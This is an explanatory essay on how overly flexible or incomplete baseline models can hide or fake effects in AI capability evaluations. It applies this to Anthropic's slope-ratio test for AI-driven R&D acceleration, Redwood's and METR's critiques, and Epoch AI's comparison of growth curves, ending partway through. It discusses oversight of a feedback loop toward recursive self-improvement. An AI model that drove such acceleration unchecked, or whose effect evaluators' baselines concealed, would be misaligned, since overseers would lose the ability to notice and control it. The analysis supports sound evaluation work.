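# Whether flexible baseline models in capability evaluations can hide the effect being measured

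## How a baseline can take in the effect it is meant to reveal

An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help, usually by setting tasks and scoring the results. A single score is weak evidence of change or benefit. Researchers who claim that progress has sped up, or that an AI assistant makes novices better at laboratory work, are comparing what they observed with what they think they would have observed otherwise. The *baseline model*, or baseline, is their account of what the data would look like without the effect under study. Physicists call it the background model, and statisticians often call it the null model. The *effect* is the departure from the baseline that the evaluation is meant to detect, such as a jump in scores, a faster trend or a gain from AI help.

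Baselines in AI evaluation commonly take one of three forms. The first is a trend line through the scores of earlier models, and a new model counts as a leap if it scores well above the line. The second is a control group that does the tasks without the AI system. The gap between this group and one that has the system estimates the *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as ordinary web search. The third is an adjusted score, which is the raw score minus whatever the evaluator attributes to something other than the ability being measured, such as practice on the test itself.

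In each case the baseline is an estimate, and evaluators must decide how flexible to make it: how sharply the trend may bend, which tools the control group may use, how large the adjustment may be. A baseline that is too flexible absorbs the effect, while one that is too rigid misses features the data would have had anyway, which then look like an effect.

### Baseline, effect and noise

One can write the data of any such evaluation as a sum:

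data = baseline + effect + noise

Noise is the scatter that would change if someone reran the evaluation. The analyst observes only the sum of the baseline, the effect and the noise, and has to assume something about the shape of each to separate them. For example, the analyst might assume that the baseline is a straight line with unknown slope and that the effect is zero for every model except the newest.

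A baseline can absorb part of an effect if some setting of its free parameters produces a pattern resembling that effect. The data then cannot determine how much of the shared pattern belongs to each, so only the part of the effect that the baseline cannot reproduce can be used to estimate the effect's size. Suppose the baseline is a straight line with a free slope, and the effect is a steady extra gain of one point per model over the whole period. The line can reproduce that effect completely, so no amount of data will reveal it.

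At the other extreme, no setting of the baseline resembles the effect at all, and statisticians call the two shapes orthogonal. *A novel approach to the bias-variance problem in bump hunting* (Williams, 2017) applies this to the search for unknown particles, where physicists look for a narrow, symmetrical bump in a spectrum. Adding antisymmetrical terms to the background model barely increases the uncertainty in the bump's size, but adding symmetrical ones does increase it, because enough of them together can form a bump. A baseline with few parameters can therefore hide more of an effect than one with many, if its parameters can better reproduce the effect's shape. The *absorption* is the share of a real effect that the fitted baseline takes up, so that it no longer shows as a departure from the baseline.

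### A jump of six points

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases nine models at equal intervals, numbered 0 to 8. Their true scores follow a straight line, except that the last model is 6 points above it. The measured scores also include noise with a known standard deviation of 2 points. The last model's deviation from the trend is three times that size, so it looks easy to detect.

The analyst makes a *two-stage fit*, first fitting the baseline to all the data and then looking for the effect in the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the baseline. The first stage uses least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Because the fit includes the ninth model, the fitted curve tilts up towards it. Averaged over the noise, the residual at the ninth model is 3.7 points with a straight line, 2.0 with a quadratic curve and 0.85 with a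 cubic, since the baseline has absorbed the rest of the jump.

These shares come from a quantity called leverage. In a least-squares fit, as Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, set out, every fitted value is a weighted sum of all the observed values, and the weights depend only on where the points lie along the horizontal axis. The weight of a point in its own fitted value is its leverage, h. Raise the ninth score by 6 points and the fitted curve at that place rises by 6h, which leaves 6(1 − h) as residual. For a straight line, teaching notes from UC Irvine give the formula as

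h = 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / SSX

where n is the number of points and SSX is the sum of the squared distances of all the x values from their mean. Here the mean is 4, the last model lies 4 steps from it, and SSX is 60. The leverage is 1/9 + 16/60 = 0.378, and 62% of the jump survives as residual. The same calculation with a squared term gives a leverage of 0.661 and leaves 34%; with a cubed term as well, the leverage is 0.859 and only 14% is left.

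Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and their sum over all the points equals the number of free parameters. Each added parameter therefore increases the leverage somewhere, and the ends of the series, where the newest model always sits, get more than an equal share. If only the fifth model had been 6 points too high, the straight line would have left 5.3 points of residual and the quadratic or cubic 4.5. With nine parameters and nine models, every leverage is 1 and the curve passes through every point, so a jump of any size leaves no residual.

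The standard check for influential points would not flag the newest model, even though the quadratic and cubic baselines absorb most of its jump. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest, as a rule of thumb, looking closely at any point whose leverage exceeds twice the average. For nine models, that threshold is 0.44 for a line, 0.67 for a quadratic and 0.89 for a cubic. The newest model's leverage is clearly below the threshold for the line and just below it for both curves. The rule is meant to find points with unusual positions, and the position of the last of nine evenly spaced points is not unusual.

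In an example from Penn State's *Studentized Residuals*, a line fitted to three points predicts 16.1 for a fourth, whose actual value is 2.1. Including the fourth point in the fit pulls the line towards it, which can make its ordinary residual look unremarkable. The course's remedy is to leave out each point in turn and measure how far it lies from the line fitted to the others.

### Estimating the jump and the trend together

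Leaving out the suspect point is a special case of a *joint fit*, in which the analyst estimates the baseline and the effect together, so that uncertainty about one widens the error on the other. For the nine models, the analyst adds one term that equals 1 for the last model and 0 for the rest, and its coefficient is the estimated jump. Dalhousie University's *Case Deletion Diagnostics* works through the algebra. Because the extra term can match the last score exactly, the other eight models alone determine the baseline. The estimated jump is the distance from the last score to the curve extrapolated from those eight. It also equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, the share of the jump that survives in the residual. Dividing each of the three shrunken residuals by its surviving share gives 6 points each time.

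The joint fit is unbiased with all three baselines because the true trend is a straight line, which is also a quadratic or a cubic whose higher terms are zero. If a baseline's family of curves did not include the true trend, the joint fit could be biased.

The estimated jump becomes less precise as h rises. Its variance is σ²/(1 − h), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so its standard error is 2/√(1 − h) points. The last column of the table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the 6-point jump.

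| Baseline | Leverage of the last model | Jump left in a two-stage fit | Standard error of the joint fit | Chance of detecting the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.38 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | 66% |
| Quadratic | 0.66 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | 42% |
| Cubic | 0.86 | 0.85 points | 5.3 points | 20% |

With a cubic baseline, four in five analysts would correctly report no significant departure from the trend, but it would be a mistake to read "not significant" as "absent". A typical 95% interval from the cubic fit runs from about −4 to +16 points. Reporting that interval shows readers that the data can hardly distinguish a large leap from a setback.

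Williams found the same trade-off between bias and variance in simulated particle searches. He planted signals of several sizes on a smooth background, generated 1,000 data sets for each setting, and fitted them with various baselines. A deliberately broad polynomial, with every term up to the tenth order, gave unbiased estimates of the signal. Its confidence intervals were about twice as long as those from a fit using the true background shape, which an experimenter would not know in practice.

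Two-stage fits can also shrink effects other than jumps at the end of a series. *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates* (2021), a paper on supernova cosmology, treats an outcome that depends on two variables with correlation ρ. If an analyst fits the first variable alone, its slope picks up part of the second variable's influence. When the analyst then fits the residuals against the second variable, the expected slope is the true one multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the effect, and a correlation of 0.8 removes nearly two thirds. More data of the same kind do not reduce the loss. In the nine-model example, leverage has the same role as ρ². Analysts who work in stages tend to adjust only the outcome for the first variable, but if they also adjust the second variable for the first, the slope agrees with the joint fit.

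Astronomers searching for planets have had this problem with far more flexible baselines. A planet's transit across its star causes a small dip in measured brightness, and the telescope adds drifts of its own. In *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (2015), a drift model with 150 components removed the drifts very well, but it also distorted the dip and made it shallower. Fitting the dip and the drifts together recovered the correct depth for a synthetic transit.

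Some astronomers doubt that fitting the signal and the drifts together is worthwhile in a search. *Periodic transit and variability search with simultaneous systematics filtering* (2015) accepts that fitting the drifts alone weakens the signal, and prefers the full model once the planet's period is known. Before then, the full model's added freedom might raise the false alarm rate, and it requires much more computation. A later review, *Synergies between Exoplanet Surveys and Variable Star Research* (2017), reports that filtering before analysis seems to work better, because joint methods have trouble separating the signal from the drifts. It also criticises proponents of joint methods for not comparing them thoroughly with the traditional approach.

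Astronomers searching a star's data for a periodic signal have to try many periods, so they can filter out the baseline first and accept a shrunken signal, as long as enough of it remains to mark the star for a second look. The case for filtering first is weak for an evaluator who asks whether the newest AI model stands above the trend, because there is only one place to look. It is stronger for an evaluator who scans a whole series for the date when the trend changed slope. In either setting, filtering first does not justify reporting the shrunken residual as the size of the effect.

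### Priors, penalties and late choices

A joint fit can still be biased if the analyst builds in a preference for the baseline. In Bayesian statistics this happens through the prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data. A penalty on large values has much the same effect in other kinds of fitting. Suppose the analyst of the nine models gives the jump a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and leaves the baseline unrestricted. The same prior reduces the typical estimate of the 6-point jump to 3.5 points with a straight line, 2.6 with a quadratic and 1.4 with a cubic. A more flexible baseline leaves weaker evidence about the jump, so the prior pulls the estimate closer to zero. If large jumps are rare, 1.4 may be a reasonable guess, but it is a poor summary of what the scores alone support.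 Priors can also move upper bounds in this way, as they have in pulsar timing.

Penalizing the baseline has the opposite effect. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) examines studies with many control variables relative to the number of observations, where statisticians often shrink the controls' coefficients to keep the fit stable. If they shrink them too much, the estimate of the treatment effect becomes biased because it includes some of the controls' influence. The paper calls this "regularization-induced confounding". The direction of the bias depends on which part of the model is penalized, so readers need to know this before judging whether an estimate is likely to be too low or too high.

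Choosing the baseline after seeing the data can also bias the estimate. Suppose an analyst starts with a straight line, tests all nine scores for curvature, and switches to a quadratic if the test is significant at the 5% level. If the trend is straight and there is no jump, the analyst switches 5% of the time. With the 6-point jump, the analyst switches 36% of the time, because a high final score resembles an upward bend. The effect therefore makes the analyst more likely to choose the baseline that hides it. The final fit shows no sign of this selection, and its standard error is calculated as if the quadratic had been planned from the start.

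Williams tested automatic versions of the practice. One procedure kept adding polynomial terms as long as each improved the fit by a set amount. Another used the Akaike information criterion, a common score that weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Both gave large biases when the planted signal was large, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Adjusting the intervals for uncertainty about which model to choose improved the Akaike method's coverage considerably, but it was still too low for large signals.

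### What happens to an upper bound

Evaluators who find no clear effect often report an *upper bound*, the largest effect consistent with the data at a stated confidence level. The procedure for a one-sided 95% bound should, over many repetitions, give a number at or above the true effect 95 times in 100. With normally distributed noise, the bound is usually the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. Reporting a bound is a stronger claim than reporting that no effect was detected, because it rules out effects larger than the bound at that confidence level.

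Suppose the analyst who made the two-stage fit treats the residual as the estimate of the jump, with an error of 2 points. The typical upper bound on the jump is then 2.0 + 3.3 = 5.3 points with the quadratic and 4.1 with the cubic, so both exclude the true jump of 6. The straight line gives a typical bound of 7.0, but the bound varies between repetitions. It falls below the true jump in 26% of repetitions with the line, 72% with the quadratic and 99% with the cubic, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

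Residuals at the last model scatter by less than 2 points, because the curve follows the noise there as well as the jump. Their correct standard deviations are 1.2 points for the quadratic and 0.75 for the cubic. An analyst who uses these values in the recipe makes the bounds more misleading. They tighten to 4.0 and 2.1, even though the residual still leaves out the part of the jump that the curve has absorbed.

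The joint fit gives typical bounds of 10.2 points for the line, 11.6 for the quadratic and 14.7 for the cubic. These bounds are loose, and more so for the more flexible baselines. This pattern is a useful check on other people's results, because with noise of known size, adding a baseline term cannot reduce the standard error of a joint estimate. A bound that keeps tightening as the baseline becomes more flexible is therefore suspect. When several baselines are plausible, particle physicists combine the bounds from all of them.

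Absorption is one of the ways a baseline can end up too high where the effect should appear. In *A model independent safeguard for unbinned Likelihood*, Priel, Rauch and colleagues (2016) simulated searches in which the assumed background differed slightly from the true one. When the assumed background was too high in the signal region, the limits were artificially strict, and an experiment could exclude effects that it had no power to detect. False discoveries became more frequent when the assumed background was too low.

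### A baseline with something missing

A false discovery of that sort does not require a flexible baseline. An *incomplete baseline* leaves out something that is present even without the effect, and the omission then looks like an effect or hides one. Suppose that the scores of the nine models follow the curve 0.2t², where t is the model's number, and that there is no jump. The analyst keeps the newest model out of the fit and puts a straight line through the first eight (t = 0 to 7). Apart from noise, the best line is 1.4t − 1.4. It predicts 9.8 points for the ninth model, whereas the curve gives 12.8, so the ninth model appears 3 points too high even though it follows the same curve as the others. If the next two models also follow the curve, they will appear 5.0 and 7.4 points too high against the same line, as if progress had sped up just where the fit ended.

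The curvature would be hard to detect from the first eight scores. Among them, the line misses the true curve by at most 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of the noise, and a test for curvature at the 5% level would detect it about one time in four. A joint fit with a straight line gives the same false 3 points, because it performs the same extrapolation. With a standard error of 2.5 points, this gap would seldom pass for a discovery on its own, but it would double the apparent size of a genuine 3-point jump. If the true curve flattened instead of steepening, following −0.2t², the line would predict 3 points too much, which would cancel a genuine 3-point jump.

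Adjusting a baseline's parameters does not fix a wrong functional form. Algeri (2019), in *Detecting new signals under background mismodelling*, drew 5,000 observations from the tail of a bell curve and fitted them with a second-degree polynomial. The polynomial fell below the true curve at the upper end of the range, which made false discoveries more likely, and the misfit at the lower end reduced sensitivity to real signals. She notes that adjusting the coefficients was unlikely to help because no second-degree polynomial had the right shape. Background errors have also affected real experiments. According to Priel and colleagues, later work attributed the excess events seen in some dark matter experiments entirely to underestimated backgrounds.

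Williams tested an extreme case of this fault. He simulated data with no signal and added to the background a hump three times as wide as the signal he was looking for. The procedure that added terms one at a time stopped early because the next term was antisymmetrical and could not help fit a symmetrical hump, although several later terms would have helped a great deal. The procedure reported a signal of more than three standard deviations in every data set, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero. The broad tenth-order baseline, whose intervals had been twice the ideal length when the background was simple, reported such a signal in 0.7% of the data sets, and its intervals contained the true value in 92%.

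## Anthropic's slope test for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to decide whether its newest models are above their trend. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing its models' risks, includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report on a model announced in April, gives two ways of reaching that threshold. AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, which Anthropic also describes as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates AI development.

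Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold, but more staff or computing power could also speed up progress. Anthropic therefore first measures whether capabilities are improving faster for any reason. It needs to investigate the cause only if they are, reasoning that AI cannot otherwise be causing an acceleration. If the baseline absorbs an acceleration, Anthropic will miss it at the first step and stop before looking for the cause.

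The measurement was new in April, and an older test had just stopped being useful. Anthropic used to give each model a set of automated research tasks, because a model that failed them could hardly speed up research. Mythos Preview did so well on them that the company no longer counts the results as evidence of safety. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because it judged from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

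### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

The measurement puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic adapted a public index made by the research organisation Epoch AI and calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Both use item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare people who sat different exams. In a common form of it, a model with ability θ has this expected score on a benchmark with difficulty d:

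expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The analyst estimates abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, so a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the two datasets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

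Anthropic then takes the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and keeps only the models that advance the frontier, meaning the highest score so far. It plots these scores against time and chooses a *breakpoint*, the date or model at which the trend may change slope. It fits one line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

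Anthropic ran the test with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio was stable. It then refitted the whole scale as of each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. These walk-forward refits are a sensible guard against false alarms, but Anthropic published no ratios from either check. It says the removals were meant to confirm "relative stability", yet it concludes that the size of the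 bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method.

### A jump divided by two months

The early slopes at the two quoted breakpoints are almost equal, so the difference between 1.86 and 4.3 comes from the late segment. With the latest breakpoint, that segment is a single step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and its slope depends heavily on the time between the two releases.

Figures from the system card for Opus 4.7, published nine days later, put the old trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. The old trend would have added 2.3 points over two months. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the total rise was therefore 8.1 points, or 3.6 times the expected rise. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the 8.1 points would have taken four months, and the ratio would have been 1.8. A later release could therefore have moved the result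 from well above the criterion to below it.

A misplaced breakpoint can also hide an acceleration. Suppose nine models appear three months apart, and the true slope doubles from 14 to 28 points a year six months before the ninth model. If the analyst sets the breakpoint at the ninth model, the early line includes half a year of fast growth and its slope is 16.6. Later models still rise at 28 points a year, so the ratio of the late slope to the early one is only 1.7 instead of 2. Setting the breakpoint six months too early has a similar effect because the late segment then includes slow growth. With a year of data after the true change, the ratio is again 1.7.

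Publishing the results for several breakpoints was therefore a useful safeguard. But the results did not show whether progress had sped up or only jumped once, because only one model lay beyond the old trend. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

### A jump or a change of slope

The Opus 4.7 card used a less flexible baseline. Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight frontier models ending with Opus 4.6, so neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 could affect the fit. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the line, within the old trend's error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the releases had been evenly spaced, a 5.8-point gap would exceed two standard errors as long as the scatter around the trend was below 2.3 points.

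The result for Opus 4.7 suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued as usual. The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. It also excludes the next model, Opus 4.8, which did not advance the frontier according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Because the ratio counts only models that advance the frontier, models close to the old trend cannot bring it down, and it may stay too high after an exceptional release. The ratio would also miss acceleration entirely if AI assistance mainly helped Anthropic build cheaper models of a given ability.

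Opus 5, released in July, made the one-time jump explanation harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 5* gives its AECI score as 162.1, slightly above Claude Fable 5's score of about 161. It was the first Opus model on the trend line that began with Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic nevertheless judged the model not more capable overall than Fable 5. When two models are this close, a small error in either score can decide whether a frontier-only fit includes the newer one.

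A baseline that allows a one-time jump can also absorb much of a lasting change in slope. Suppose the old trend rises by 14 points a year, the pace doubles, and three models are released two, four and six months later. Their scores will be 2.3, 4.7 and 7.0 points above the old line. An analyst who assumes a jump of 4.7 points and no change in slope will miss the three scores by at most 2.3 points. Frontier models' scores are uncertain enough that the analyst could not easily tell a jump from a change in slope. The two predictions diverge for later releases, because the gap above the old line keeps growing only if the acceleration lasts.

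By autumn, later releases favoured a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, still reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" on the company's internal measures, and says external testing was consistent with this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In November, with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic dropped the explanation of a one-time jump and called the trend "better modeled by a change of slope", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Its estimate was 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28).

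METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated a ratio of 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its estimate was higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview, but the internal models rule that out. An outsider's baseline therefore depends on which models a company chooses to release, as well as on how the outsider fits them.

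### How the scale and the old trend can move

The scores of older models are estimates. When Anthropic adds a model or benchmark and refits the AECI, the refit can change the estimated difficulties of existing benchmarks and the scores of models released years earlier. The early slope in the Mythos Preview card was 15.7 points a year, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Nine days later, the line through Opus 4.6 had a slope of 13.6. A refit, a different choice of models or a different fitting method could explain the change. For any given late slope, the lower early slope makes the ratio of late to early slope 15% higher.

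If a refit stretched the whole scale evenly, both slopes would grow by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same. Uneven stretching is a more serious problem. It is most likely at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the newest models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level. A near-perfect score shows that a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, but gives little information about how much. The few hard benchmarks therefore largely determine the length of the last step, which affects the late slope. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the selection of benchmarks. It used only the set it already tracked, which at least prevented it from choosing tests to suit the result.

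To obtain error bars, Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. These bars show how much the scores depend on individual benchmarks, but they may be too narrow. For a simple average, the standard deviation across random 80% subsets is only half the standard error that would apply if the benchmarks were a sample from a larger pool. By contrast, thezvi reports that in his experience the scores are much more reliable than their official error bars suggest. Neither view settles how uncertain the ratio is, because resampling benchmarks does not vary the breakpoint, the release dates or the choice of models.

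In the Mythos 5.2 analysis, 32 of 100 refits gave a ratio of 2 or more. A modest change in the benchmarks was therefore enough to move the estimate across the criterion, but this does not mean there is a 32% probability that the pace had doubled.

The result also depends on the period chosen to represent normal progress. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% faster than in the chosen period, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. The ratio could also understate AI's total contribution, because it measures only acceleration beyond the old slope, which already includes any help AI gave researchers before October 2025.

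*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The wider comparison has more data, but it does not isolate Anthropic, so a speed-up there can disappear in an average over companies that did not have one.

### The case for human research

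In April, Anthropic accepted that its capability trend had steepened but denied that AI had caused a doubling. It gave four reasons, which it described as independent.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had done the work. Anthropic concluded from them that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the earlier, less capable models available at the time. Interviews can establish who had an idea and how they developed it, which a trend line cannot. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and admitted that this was the part of its case it could least substantiate in public, though it gave external reviewers more information.

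Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of building it, and any AI assistance in that work came from older models. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the bend, those older models would be responsible, and nobody could yet observe what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI assistance. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. The company took this uplift seriously but argued that research does not speed up as much as the staff do, because promising ideas also need large experiments, which require computing power. It calculated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times the reported uplift.

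Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic noted a selection bias because it had concentrated on positive claims.

Together, these reasons make a good case that AI did not supply the main ideas behind Mythos Preview. They are weaker evidence against AI having helped a little with many tasks, such as by speeding up coding or letting researchers run more experiments each week. A researcher may know that a colleague had the decisive idea but not know how much longer the team would have taken without AI.

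Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes two of the reasons. On timing, it argues that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one. It considers this a minor or moderate issue, but the point damages Anthropic's argument because the threshold is meant to catch a feedback loop early.

Its larger objection concerns the productivity calculation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines every employee working L times as fast without AI, while the computing power available for experiments stays the same. It estimates that AI research would then progress L^0.55 times as fast. It attributes two thirds of AI progress to such research and one third to larger training runs, which gives

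overall speed-up = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

For L = 4, the result is about 1.75. A doubling needs L of about 5.3, far below the 40 implied by Anthropic's statement. Redwood is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A doubling needs L of about 21 if the exponent is 0.3, but only 3.7 if it is 0.7, in which case a true fourfold speed-up would already meet the criterion.

Redwood doubts that the survey measured L. Its own estimate of L at the time was about 1.55, which gives an overall speed-up of only 1.2 in the formula. If respondents meant something looser than working four times as fast at everything, Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even though its statement about the required uplift is wrong. The published calculation cannot rule out a doubling, because readers don't know what the survey question measured or which formula Anthropic used.

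### An explanation without a size

Anthropic attributed the bend to human research, which expanded the baseline to include a set of human discoveries as well as the old trend. If the size of that addition is left open, it can account for any departure from the trend, and no benchmark scores could count as evidence that AI accelerated progress.

Based on the published figures, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 and an old slope of 13.6 points a year, doubling the slope for two months would produce an excess of 2.3 points. Mythos Preview's excess was 5.8 points, so the human discoveries must have been worth at least 3.5 points if the part AI might have caused was below a doubling. Anthropic did not say how many points the discoveries were worth, so readers cannot check whether they reach 3.5. The company could estimate this by training smaller models with and without the new methods, though the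 gain might differ at full scale.

If a few human discoveries had caused a one-time jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from the new level. Opus 4.7 seemed to fit the old trend, but by November Anthropic itself preferred a change of slope. That change could still be attributed to human researchers if they had kept making discoveries at a faster rate, but this explanation would again fit any result unless Anthropic had stated in advance how many such discoveries it expected.

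### What outside reviewers found

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic took their findings into account. An external partner also gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Such tests of performance on a research problem cannot measure how much the model would speed up Anthropic's research.

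METR's later assessment addressed that question directly. Besides the benchmark scores, its researchers saw data on computing power and staffing and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview came about could therefore still be correct, even though METR's account of October 2026 is quite different.

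By a strict reading of the criterion, METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling by AI. A ratio of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. At the same 80% share, the total ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI to account for a doubling. Infobae gives METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3, which includes 2.25. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

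In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

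Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is an improvement on an unquantified explanation because it comes from an independent group, but readers still have to trust the group's judgement. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

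Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason for secrecy is plausible, though it applies more strongly to the methods behind a gain than to its size.

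When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still said it believed that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. thezvi objects that an interval reaching 2.28 cannot support much confidence in that. The day after the release, the company updated its S-1, which US companies file before selling shares to the public, to disclose that it had determined it met the threshold. The policy applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and the company based its decision on the progress it expects from future models.

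## Epoch AI's comparison of eight growth curves

Anthropic's slope test assumes that progress follows one straight line before the breakpoint and another after it. Epoch AI, which runs the public index that Anthropic adapted, tried several other shapes. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight curves to four measures of AI capability and ranks the curves by how well they forecast later models.

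One measure is that public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. Epoch built the other two measures itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

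| Curve | Form | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | 4 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

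Epoch listed the curves from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, which only loosely matches their order of flexibility. The hyperbola rises to infinity at a finite date, but it has one fewer free parameter than the reasoning split. The split fits a separate line to reasoning models, so it can fit both a jump and a change of slope. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

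Epoch constrained most of the curves so that they could bend only upwards. Only the split and the line with an optional bend could represent a slowdown, and neither levels off gradually. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a curve that does, an S-shaped sigmoid, to METR's data and concluded that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. METR rejects such fits because the early part of a sigmoid resembles an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Later results also went against the sigmoid, as the longest measured horizon gained more hours in under three months than in all the years before. It rose from 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

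### Ranking the curves by their forecasts

Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to a certain date, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added one observation and repeated the process until it ran out of data. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024.

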